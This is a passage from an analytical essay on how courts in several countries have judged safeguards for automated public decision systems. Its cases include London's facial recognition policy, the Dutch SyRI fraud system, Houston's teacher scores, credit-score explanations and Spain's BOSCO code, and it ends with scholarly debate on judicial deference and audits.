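On one reading, the judges did their job. They could decide only the case the claimants had brought, and Squires, who had proposed specific safeguards for the rules in *Bridges*, suggested none that the Met's policy lacked. The judges said they were not ruling on the merits of facial recognition, and that whether the Met's use of watchlists was an effective style of policing was "another question". The requirement of clear rules also gave the police more reason to change theirs. Big Brother Watch itself credits the lawsuit with prompting the 2024 review, which removed broad categories such as the "associates" of people on a watchlist.

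On the other reading, the court never reached the important question of whether the police need to scan millions of people and whether their safeguards protect those people in practice. Page thinks the policy's legality rests on an incomplete analysis. The claimants are partly responsible, since they chose the argument, but the judges are responsible for calling a safeguard "effective" based on its text and for setting aside evidence that could have tested that description.

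The first reading is right that the ruling establishes that the Met has rules capable of preventing arbitrary deployments. But the second is right that this should reassure people little, because the ruling is not evidence that officers follow those rules.

### The appeal and new legislation

Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal on the day of the judgment. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reported that Carlo planned to appeal too. It was still unclear in early December 2026 whether the Court of Appeal would hear the case.

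The judges declined to consider permanent facial recognition cameras, calling this speculation, although the Met had already installed some in Croydon, south London. In June 2026 the force announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in the six-month Croydon pilot, leading to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reported that there would be dozens of new cameras and that the campaign group Liberty wanted the Met to pause until Parliament had legislated.

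The UK government opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025 and responded in November 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said the law would set "parameters and principles" and that she would not expect the police to use the cameras over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws after criticism*. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) identifies the Police Reform Bill as the legislation for the changes in England and Wales. It also reports that the existing commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

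An independent watchdog could supply the outside review that the Met's policy lacks, if it has enough power. To check whether the proportionality assessment works, it would need to see the completed forms and the refused applications. It would also need false-alert figures for each ethnic group and an estimate of how many people from each group walked past the cameras. If it can only inspect policies, it will have roughly the same information the judges had in April.

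## Safeguards that nobody outside can check: SyRI and the disclosure cases

In *Thompson and Carlo*, the Met had at least published its rules for choosing where to use facial recognition. The Dutch government published far less about SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or risk indication system), which searched linked government records for signs of benefit and tax fraud. The legislation contained many safeguards, but the government kept secret how the software selected people. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck the legislation down, largely because nobody outside the government could check whether the safeguards were sufficient.

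### How SyRI worked

Dutch officials linked records for years before SyRI had its own legislation. In a project that began in 2005, they compared water companies' consumption figures with other records to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised the project, and investigators then built a closed environment, known as the "black box", for linking records. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from January 2014.

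As The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes it, a SyRI project worked like this:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs for a project. They had to state its purpose, the data they would supply and the risk model, which is a set of indicators of possible fraud.
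2. An advisory group of officials gave its opinion, and the minister announced the start in the Government Gazette.
3. A separate agency linked the records, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, and a total above a fixed threshold made that person a potential hit.
4. The agency decoded the potential hits and sent them to an analysis unit at the labour inspectorate. Staff there removed false positives and decided who was worth investigating.
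5. The minister sent risk reports on the remaining people to the bodies that had asked for the project, and kept the reports in a register for up to two years. Nobody had to tell the people concerned.

SyRI could use records from 17 categories, including work, fines, taxes, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that it could not use.

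The legislation limited which bodies could take part and bound their staff to confidentiality. Each body had to justify the data it supplied. If the analysis unit cleared a potential hit, officials had to destroy that person's data within four weeks. The participating bodies had to report to the minister within 20 months on what the risk reports had led to, and the minister had to use their answers to evaluate the risk model.

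Most of these safeguards protect people against leaks and snooping. Only the staff check and the evaluation concern whether the software picks the right people.

### Did SyRI have to work?

Several civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First, sued the State. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They argued, among other things, that SyRI's projects had produced no results, so the State could not claim to need the system.

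The court rejected that argument. The State had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants had not disputed the figures. The judges thought this justified Parliament's view that there was a pressing social need for action. They added that European case law did not require the State to show beforehand that SyRI was effective.

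But SyRI was hardly new by the hearing in October 2019. Officials had used it or its precursors in 22 projects between 2008 and 2014, and had announced five more under the new legislation. Three of those five dated from 2015 and 2016, so their 20-month deadline for reporting results had passed. The State should therefore have been able to say how many risk reports had led investigators to fraud. The judgment contains no such number, and the court deferred to a prediction instead.

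The fraud figures could not show whether SyRI worked, because they measure the amount of fraud and not how much of it SyRI detected.

The court's position is defensible, because the claimants were attacking legislation that allowed new risk models, and poor results from a few neighbourhoods would not prove that every later project would fail. The point also did not affect the result, since the State lost anyway. It would matter in a case where a system had open, well-designed safeguards but found hardly any fraud, because that system could pass this part of the test.

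### What the court could not check

The judges were much stricter about the safeguards. The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the State described it as a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records and looked for discrepancies. The court held that it could not assess the State's account because the State had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, which the court called "a deliberate choice".

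The court gave the State some benefit of the doubt. It accepted, based on what ministers had told Parliament, that SyRI was not then using deep learning, but it took into account that the legislation allowed it.

The State also argued that the inspectorate had validated the risk model, and that practice had shown the model's indicators could point to a higher risk of fraud. The court replied that neither the legislation nor the State's evidence gave it any insight into that validation.

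An indicator can be "verified" in the State's sense and still be a poor guide to who is committing fraud. Suppose 300 of 10,000 households in a neighbourhood are committing fraud, and an indicator applies to 20% of those 300 and 5% of the others.

- Fraudulent households flagged: 20% × 300 = 60
- Honest households flagged: 5% × 9,700 = 485
- Share of flagged households committing fraud: 60 ÷ 545 ≈ 11%

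The flagged households have a higher risk than the neighbourhood as a whole, 11% compared with 3%, but about nine in ten of them are honest. Without the validation results, the court could not tell whether SyRI's indicators were better or worse than this.

The same problem arose with discrimination. The State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that looking for fraud mainly in those districts finds more fraud there, which confirms the districts' reputation. The court found a risk that the software would make biased links, for instance with low income or an immigrant background, and it could not assess whether the safeguards sufficiently neutralised this risk. It did not find that SyRI discriminated, or that choosing such districts was always unlawful.

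The State pointed to the staff who checked potential hits. In the PNR case, the EU's Court of Justice later accepted human checks on airline passengers, subject to strict conditions that included records for outsiders to inspect. The Hague court found SyRI's human check insufficient, partly because the inspectorate did not disclose how its staff made the final selection. It had similar objections to other safeguards:

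| Safeguard | The court's objection |
|---|---|
| Each body checks that its data are necessary | Nobody independent reviews the combined data beforehand |
| An advisory group considers each project | Its advice is not binding, and its members have an interest in fighting fraud |
| A data protection impact assessment | Officials did one before the GDPR applied, and none for any of the five projects |
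| The data protection authority supervises | It monitors only in general, and only afterwards |

The inspectorate also sat on the advisory group, could take part in projects, and decided who was worth investigating. The State did not explain how it kept these roles apart.

The court concluded that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. Verifiable here means that an affected person, a court or an independent body can check how a system and its safeguards function. The State had to justify the interference, so the missing information counted against it. But the court did not ask the State for its results when considering effectiveness.

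### Secrecy and people who game the system

The State argued that the indicators had to stay secret because people would adapt their behaviour if they knew them. People could do this with some indicators. One of the few examples the government had given was a person with several lock-up garages who registers multiple vehicles in a short time. Someone who knows that this attracts attention can register the vehicles in a relative's name.

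The court did not insist on publication, though. It wanted insight into the risk model "or at least" further legal safeguards to make up for the lack of insight. An independent body could have tested the model in confidence and published only its error rates, without tipping anyone off. The risk that people would game the system is a good reason not to publish the indicators, but it does not explain why the State showed the judges nothing they could verify.

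The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect for the claimants and the people they represented, but it left in place the section that let public bodies share data to fight fraud. It refused to order the State to destroy all the data. It also refused to order disclosure of the risk models from two projects, since the claimants could ask for them in separate proceedings before an administrative court. Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019, and the government did not appeal, according to Privacy First. The case ended SyRI without establishing whether it had caught fraudsters or singled out immigrants.

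### Houston's secret teacher scores

Three years earlier, a Texas judge had considered a case about a secret formula that could lead to teachers losing their jobs. The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and withheld its method as a trade secret, even from the district.

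The score made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the district's request to dismiss the teachers' union's lawsuit before trial.

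Judge Stephen Smith let the due process claim go ahead. A teacher facing dismissal must know the reasons in enough detail to show any error, and Houston's teachers could not do this:

- The district neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to do so.
- The union's expert could not reproduce them, despite having much more access to the computer code than any teacher.
- Each score depended on other teachers' scores. The district had told staff that it would not correct a single mistake promptly, because this meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might change other people's results.

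Smith relied on a 1982 case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, which made retesting impossible, and an appeal court held that this denied the controllers due process. Smith thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is routine whereas the teacher scores were new and disputed.

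The district replied that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but wrote that the remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had dealt with a trade secret by warning judges about it, whereas Smith made the public body that had chosen a secret product bear the consequences of the secrecy.

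The teachers lost their claim that the scores did not measure good teaching. They argued that the method was biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, gave unstable results and disagreed with other measures of quality. Smith noted that the two sides disputed whether anyone had validated the algorithms. He dismissed the claim anyway, because the Constitution required only a rational connection between the scores and the district's goal, and allowed governments to use "blunt tools". He also cited a union expert's concession that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

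Smith separated two kinds of accuracy: whether SAS's program calculated a score correctly from the right data, and whether the score reflects how well the person teaches. Only the first was open to a serious challenge, and checking it would miss a large source of error, which is chance. Houston divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and rated anyone below −1 as "below" and anyone below −2 as "well below". Suppose 1,000 teachers are exactly average and the method is otherwise perfect. If the results follow a bell curve, chance alone would put about 136 of them in the "below" group and 23 in the "well below" group. Any of those 23 who obtained all the data and code would calculate the same bad score again.

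The parties settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, said that the district agreed to limit its use of such scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The public learned nothing more about the formula.

### An explanation for a refused phone contract

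In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the case as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. CK asked how the agency had reached that result, and it replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

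In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining itself properly. The enforcement authority then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. She went to another court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should provide a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check that the information was true.

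The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The agency cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula, because most people would not understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

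If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not keep a rule that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. The same procedure would have addressed the Dutch State's worry that people would game the system, because a judge can examine a model without publishing it.

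The right is useful to CK. If the agency tells her that she would have passed with a different address, she can object that her address is a poor guide to whether she pays her bills. But an explanation of one decision cannot show how often the agency's scores are wrong. To find that out, someone would have to compare many people's scores with whether they later paid. Even the expert's list would show only that the agency treated similar people consistently, which it could do even if their scores were wrong.

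Enforcing the right was also slow. When the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court found that CK had not received a proper explanation, the dispute over what she should get was still going on.

### The source code of BOSCO

Spain offers poorer households a discount on their electricity bills. In 2018 the government made existing recipients register again, and software called BOSCO checked whether they qualified, according to the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE 2026). The original scheme was meant for an estimated five million households.

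An electricity company enters the applicant's details into BOSCO, which returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. Applicants who get a red flag receive no reasons, though they can complain to the consumer authorities.

Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. In 2019 the national transparency council gave it the right to the technical specification and the results of tests checking the program against it, but not to the code. In Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), after Civio had lost twice in court, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code.

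One of the government's two main objections was copyright. The judges thought this objection weak because the State had written the program to carry out a public duty, not to sell it. They added that the government could require Civio to keep the code confidential or use it only for the purpose of its request.

The other was security, as government experts had warned that publishing the code would help attackers find weaknesses and reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant was a victim of domestic violence. The court accepted that the risk existed but pointed out that it applies to any program, so treating it as decisive would mean nobody could ever see a public body's code. It also noted that outside scrutiny can expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app.

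The Spanish judges also held that a description of what BOSCO was supposed to do did not guarantee enough transparency, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the program followed the law. They gave this extra weight because no independent authority supervised such software, and because an automatic program repeats an error in every similar case.

The code is unusually informative here because the law defines who qualifies. Civio said it had found that BOSCO wrongly rejected widows and made large families give a consent that the rules did not require. A programmer with the code and the regulations can look for mistakes like these line by line. The 30% cut that lawyers discovered in Oregon's care assessment tool was the same kind of error.

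The code alone can't show how many eligible people go without the discount, because a correct program gives wrong answers if the tax office's records are out of date, and some people never apply. Reading the code doesn't prove that the government is running the same version. Civio would also need a sample of real applications, with personal details removed, and BOSCO's decisions on them. For a system that predicts behaviour, such as SyRI or a credit score, reading the code is even less informative, because no regulation defines the correct prediction.

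### What each ruling lets people test

| Case | What the court required | Who sees it | What they can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | No disclosure, but the legislation on it no longer applies | Nobody | Nothing |
| Houston | No disclosure, and a settlement later limited the scores | Nobody | Nothing |
| Dun & Bradstreet | An explanation of the individual decision | The person affected, with disputed secrets going to an authority or court | Whether the reasons make sense in one case |
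| BOSCO | The source code | Civio | Whether the program follows the law |

None of these rulings requires the data needed to measure effect, and the claimants had mostly not asked for it. Civio wanted code, CK wanted reasons, and the teachers wanted the district to stop using its system. A lawyer in a similar case could also ask for outcomes, such as the share of risk reports that led to proven fraud. These figures don't reveal trade secrets or help fraudsters. An independent auditor could produce them without anyone publishing the formula.

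Courts in The Hague and Houston still held secrecy against the defendants, which gives public bodies a reason to buy systems they can explain. It gives them less reason to find out whether those systems work, since a government could cure the defect that the Hague judges found by publishing a detailed explanation of a bad risk model.

### The Netherlands after SyRI

The Dutch government continued to pursue record linking after the judgment. In April 2020, two months later, it sent Parliament a bill on data processing by partnerships of public and private bodies. The bill was aimed mainly at organised and financial crime. Opponents called it "Super SyRI", and the data protection authority advised the Senate to reject it. The Senate passed it in June 2024, and it took effect in March 2025. The law provides for audits and for committees that advise on whether the processing is lawful, so it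 has more written safeguards than the SyRI legislation. Whether outsiders can verify these safeguards will depend on what the audits measure and how much of the audits the partnerships publish.

Amsterdam tried a more open approach with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to examine more closely. According to a joint 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality, gender and age. The developers chose a type of model whose workings people could follow and tested it for bias. They also consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the plan. The city spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

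Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers adjusted the training data, and the difference shrank. In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on real applications, and this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

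A judge who reviewed Smart Check on paper before the pilot would probably have approved it, since it had nearly everything that the Hague court had found lacking in SyRI. The faults appeared only when the city compared the model's flags with what investigators found. Amsterdam dropped the model in November 2023, without a court order.

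## When courts defer, and whether they should

Judges have seldom asked defendants for results like those that led Amsterdam to drop Smart Check. For each of the main cases, the table gives the safeguard at issue, the most the court required anyone to prove about it, which side was harmed by missing evidence, and the outcome.

| Case | Safeguard at issue | Highest level of proof required | Who bore the cost of missing evidence | Result |
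|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | Judge's discretion and written warnings | Adequacy, with operation checked in one transcript | Loomis | State won |
| *K.W.*, Idaho, 2016 | Appeals | Operation | State | Claimants won |
| Houston teachers, 2017 | Chance to dispute a score | Adequacy | District on due process, teachers on accuracy | Due process claim went ahead |
| *Ewert*, Canada, 2018 | Research on the risk tools | Operation | Prison service under the statute, Ewert under the constitution | Each side won in part |
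| *Puttaswamy*, India, 2018 | Other means of identification | Existence | Petitioners | Government won on exclusion |
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | Staff checks and supervision | Adequacy that outsiders could verify | State | Claimants won |
| *Bridges*, England and Wales, 2020 | Officer's check of each match, and tests for bias | Operation | Police | Bridges won on three of five grounds |
| *Velesaca*, New York, 2020 | Individual custody review | Operation | Neither, since the claimants had the agency's data | Preliminary injunction |
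| Passenger data, EU, 2022 | Human check of each match | Adequacy | Claimants | Directive survived on a strict reading |
| Uber drivers, Netherlands, 2023 | Review by two employees | Operation | Uber | Three of four drivers won |
| *Thompson and Carlo*, London, 2026 | Written policy | Adequacy | Claimants | Police won |

No court in the table required proof that the safeguard reduced error or harm. The Idaho judge came closest, but his error figures measured the formula's mistakes, not whether appeals corrected them. The courts disagreed about whether a good design on paper was enough.

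### Five possible explanations

The kind of challenge explains part of the disagreement. Courts ruled on whether safeguards were adequate when people challenged rules as written, as in the cases on SyRI, passenger data and the Met's cameras, and on how safeguards operated when people challenged what an organisation had done, as the Uber drivers and the immigrants detained in New York did. *Loomis* doesn't fit, because Loomis was challenging his own sentence and the justices still reasoned mostly from what judges could do with a score. The distinction also doesn't predict who wins, since courts struck down SyRI but upheld the Met's policy. Courts also partly choose how to classify a challenge. The Indian petitioners complained about people going without food, but the majority treated this as an attack on an Act of Parliament.

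*Ewert* gives better support to the view that a specific duty to inquire matters. On the same evidence, Ewert won the claim that rested on such a duty and lost the two that did not. This is close to a controlled comparison, which litigation rarely offers. *Bridges* also supports the importance of such a duty, but claimants can win without one, as they did in Idaho and New York. For the Uber drivers, Article 22 of the GDPR had a similar effect, because Uber could avoid it only by showing that a human had really taken part in the decisions.

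Secrecy weakened the cases of the Dutch State, the Houston school district and the Welsh police. *Loomis* is again the exception, since the State won even though the maker of COMPAS withheld its formula. This may be because Loomis could at least check his 21 answers, and because the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

What claimants plead limits what a court can require. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the Met's policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty, so the judges did not have to weigh its results. Bridges argued five grounds on appeal and won three, which Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called a narrow victory. But broad pleading does not guarantee success. The Indian petitioners raised exclusion directly and lost.

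The amount of disruption a ruling would cause fits the outcomes better than the size of the system does. Aadhaar, which had enrolled over a billion people, and the passenger data rules, which cover air travellers across the EU, both survived, but Jamaica's identity scheme, which would have covered every resident, was struck down. Jamaica's scheme had not started, and several Dutch municipalities had already dropped SyRI. When a public body lost a case about a system in daily use, the court usually left the system running. The British and Canadian courts issued declarations, the Idaho judge ordered repairs, and the New York order targeted the no-release policy, not the software. Kenya's High Court, which halted the distribution of identity cards, is an exception.

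Eleven cases are too few to prove a cause, though they can suggest a pattern. Five yes-or-no explanations allow 32 combinations, nearly three times the number of cases, so some explanation will fit by chance. The cases are also famous ones from several legal systems, not a random sample.

The column on missing evidence closely matches the results, but partly by definition, since a side that loses because nobody measured something has been disadvantaged by the missing evidence. The match still suggests that a claimant's lawyer should start by looking for a legal rule that counts missing evidence against the defendant, whether that is a duty to inquire, a burden of justification or an exemption with conditions the defendant must meet.

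### A thousand employment cases

A much larger sample exists for an older kind of safeguard. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination in the United States, employers set up grievance procedures, equal opportunity offices and formal evaluation systems. The statute required none of these. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, argued that judges came to treat them as evidence of compliance anyway. They called the process legal endogeneity, because a law meant to control organisations ends up taking its content from them. It works like this:

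1. The statute is vague about what an employer must do.
2. Employers create structures that signal respect for the law, and these spread until they look normal.
3. Employers' lawyers present the structures in court as proof of good faith.
4. Judges, most of whom have helped run organisations or represented large ones, infer that an employer with such structures does not discriminate.
5. Employers learn that the structures protect them whether or not they prevent discrimination.

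The researchers tested this on a random sample of 1,024 opinions by federal trial and appeal courts from 1965 to 1999. Law students read each opinion and coded how the judge had treated 45 kinds of structure. They recorded deference when a judge used a structure as evidence of non-discrimination without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. They did not count a case if the judge had examined the structure even minimally, so the figures are low estimates.

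*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) gives examples of courts deferring to employers' procedures. In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeal court held it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a woman who alleged harassment by her supervisor pointed out that the company's policy required her to report it to that supervisor first. The judge acknowledged this but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

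Edelman and colleagues found that deference became more common over time. In the trial courts it appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts they found none before 1980, but it appeared in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. Deference was most likely when the employee lacked clout, and when the judge had to decide something nobody can observe directly, such as an employer's motive.

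The 2015 article found that employees won at least partially in 43% of cases. In its statistical model, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the odds of a full or partial win by about two thirds, which would lower a 43% chance to about 20%. A structure that the judge examined and found adequate would lower it to about 19%, so employers gained almost as much from an unexamined structure as from an approved one. Judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

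Krieger and colleagues could not tell whether deference led judges to rule for employers or whether judges cited the employers' policies after they had already decided. Two findings made them doubt that the second explanation was complete. The link between deference and rulings for employers was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees slightly more. It was also just as strong when employers asked to end the case before trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Neither finding is conclusive, because a liberal judge with a weak case before her might also cite a grievance procedure to explain an uncomfortable result.

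These were disputes about human prejudice, and the sample ends before most of the systems in the table existed. The theory still predicts that judges will examine software safeguards such as impact assessments, trained reviewers and audits less often as they become standard. The risk should be greatest when a court cannot easily see whether a safeguard works. For example, it may be unable to tell whether a reviewer actually thought about a case. The prediction could be tested, but repeating the 1,024-opinion study on automated decisions would require far more rulings than courts have produced so far.

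### Four premises of the argument for deference

Defenders of deference usually begin by arguing that judges are not engineers or statisticians, and that a judge who misunderstands a model may ban a good one. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. During the deliberations over another technical case, Justice Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," as quoted in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026).

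Judges' limited technical competence is a good reason for them not to rewrite a formula, but they can still ask whether anybody tested it. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal refused to choose between two experts on facial recognition but still found that the police had not checked their software for bias. Courts can also appoint experts, as the Vienna court did in the credit-scoring case. And a judge who cannot follow the tool is badly placed to say that a warning or a human check is adequate for it, so the argument from competence weighs against confident approval as much as confident rejection.

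A second premise is that elected bodies carry the responsibility. Voters can remove a government that runs a cruel benefits system, but they can't remove a judge. This argument is strongest on questions of policy, such as how many wrongful refusals to tolerate. It is weaker on questions of fact, because voters and legislators can't punish a minister for an error rate that nobody has counted. Often the body that chose the system was also unelected. For example, a corrections department chose COMPAS, and a police force chose NeoFace Watch.

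American constitutional law has long recognised an exception to deference for laws that target "discrete and insular minorities", whom ordinary politics may fail to protect. Justice Stone suggested in a footnote to *Carolene Products* (1938) that courts should look harder at such laws, and John Hart Ely later built a theory of judicial review on that idea. Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends it to automated systems, which are often designed by private contractors and learn from data in which minorities are often missing or over-represented. One of Katyal's examples is a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid budget fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. She won in court because the contractor had no "ascertainable standards".

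The analogy is loose, since having little data on people is different from denying them the vote. But the underlying worry still holds, because the people whom a welfare or prison system misjudges tend to be few, poor or unpopular, and a majority can easily tolerate errors that affect other people. Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check is a fair counterexample, but the city made it after measuring the model's errors.

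Another argument for deference is that good process tends to produce better decisions and makes officials answerable. But its effect on decisions is uneven. Human review improves results where reviewers know something the software does not and can make them worse elsewhere, while the *Loomis* warnings did not change bail decisions in the experiments. Employment research is similarly mixed. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which employers who had to meet hiring or promotion targets employed more women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. A court can accept that process matters in general and still ask for evidence about the particular process the defendant relies on.

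The last premise is that courts need rules they can apply. A judge can read a policy in an afternoon, but a dispute over error rates may take weeks and several experts, and opponents of any programme could always demand another study. Caputo describes a revision to one American air-quality standard, for fine particles, that changed a single number but took regulators three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

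That danger is real, but its extent depends on what judges ask for. Judges can more easily apply a requirement to count known things, such as how many appeals people brought and how many of them an independent re-check found were rightly decided, than settle whether guidance is "structured" enough. Every later claimant can also rely on one study. Agencies with small systems could reasonably do less, and a new system has no results to count.

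Together, the premises justify deference to forecasts and to choices between aims, but they give much weaker support for deference when a system has already run for years.

### Comparing software with officials

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, argue that the software failures critics list should be weighed against the failures of officials, because governments have to choose between the two. Officials, they argue, get tired, favour evidence for what they already believe, and treat people differently by race. American disability officials differ markedly in how they decide claims. One study estimated that algorithms could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. Another estimated that they could help inspectors find as many as 600% more violators of water-pollution rules.

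They conclude that nothing inherent in American law prevents officials from using automation responsibly. They read *Loomis* as an example, because the score was not the "determinative factor" in the sentence. They also think software can improve accountability, because its designers have to state its goal with mathematical precision.

Comparing software with officials is fair, because a court that demanded perfection from software would often keep something worse. But the comparison requires evidence. Coglianese and Lai tell administrators to ask whether a tool is likely to outperform the existing process, and nobody can answer that from a policy document. The 42% figure is calculated as if the algorithm's ranking decided who went to jail, but real judges often depart from such scores. Automation can also perform much worse than officials. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS accused more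 than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and 93% of the charges later proved wrong.

Stating a goal precisely does not help much when the goal is a poor stand-in for what the law requires, as with Idaho's formula, which was precise to the cent. Precision also makes officials answerable only if outsiders can read the rules, and SyRI's points and thresholds were precise but secret.

Pasquale (2021) argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* that every significant dispute with the state should include a chance to explain one's case, a human decision, reasons and an appeal, however accurate the machine. Pasquale imagines a government offering disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media and end their benefits without appeal. Some claimants might accept and be better off on average. Pasquale still wants courts to refuse to enforce such bargains,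 because they offend the claimant's dignity.

Evidence of effect has limits. A court that looked only at error rates could approve a system with no hearings as long as it made few mistakes. Pasquale's four features are better seen as a minimum that accuracy cannot replace, and a government still has to show that they operate.

### Procedural fetishism

In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argues that the debate about safeguards distracts from larger questions. Zalnieriute defines procedural fetishism as an overemphasis on procedural safeguards combined with a belief that transparency and due process can restrain power. On this account, courts like procedure because it looks neutral, and they can improve the procedures around a surveillance programme without saying whether the state should run it at all. Zalnieriute also argues that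 judges assess surveillance only by how strict its rules are, not by whether it achieves its declared goals.

Zalnieriute adds that procedure makes people more willing to accept a result, so a safeguard can strengthen a harmful practice without changing it. Companies benefit in the same way. The essay cites a review of 26 studies of European and American privacy laws. None of the studies found a meaningful effect on people's privacy, although businesses had created many checklists and appointed many privacy officers to comply with the laws.

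In *Burning Bridges*, Zalnieriute applies the argument to the Welsh facial recognition case. The Court of Appeal found that the police had broken the law, but it accepted that scanning very large numbers of people could be a proportionate way to catch suspects. It also did not require the police to reveal how the software worked. The force said it would continue using the technology once it had dealt with the court's specific points. Zalnieriute concludes that the ruling would legitimise an expansion of facial recognition.

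Events have partly supported this. London's police wrote more detailed rules, won in court in April 2026 and announced fixed cameras for the West End two months later. But the account is too sweeping. The equality ruling in *Bridges* concerned whether the police had looked for bias, and better drafting could not have satisfied it. The Hague court's finding that nobody could verify SyRI's safeguards was enough to end the system.

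A judge could meet Edelman's complaint by examining whether safeguards work. That would not satisfy Zalnieriute, for whom a perfectly supervised network of cameras would still be mass surveillance. Zalnieriute proposes an international treaty that binds companies directly, bans on some uses of biometrics, and the taxation and break-up of large AI firms. Those are mostly tasks for legislatures, but a judge can contribute by using figures for benefits and harms when ruling on proportionality, so that the ruling isn't about paperwork alone.

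### Deference to audit

Caputo proposes that courts should defer to an agency because somebody has audited its software, and not because the agency is expert. The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each important system. Among other things, this would record:

- what the system decides, and whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice;
- where the data came from;
- how accurate the system is for different groups of people;
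- how testers tried to make it fail, and what they found;
- how the agency monitors it, and every change to it;
- what the supplier refuses to disclose, and why.

If the agency met set audit standards and an independent body verified this, a court would presume the technical side of a decision was reasonable. Claimants could rebut the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not by arguing that algorithms are untrustworthy in general. When an update significantly changed results, the agency would have to revise the dossier and give public notice.

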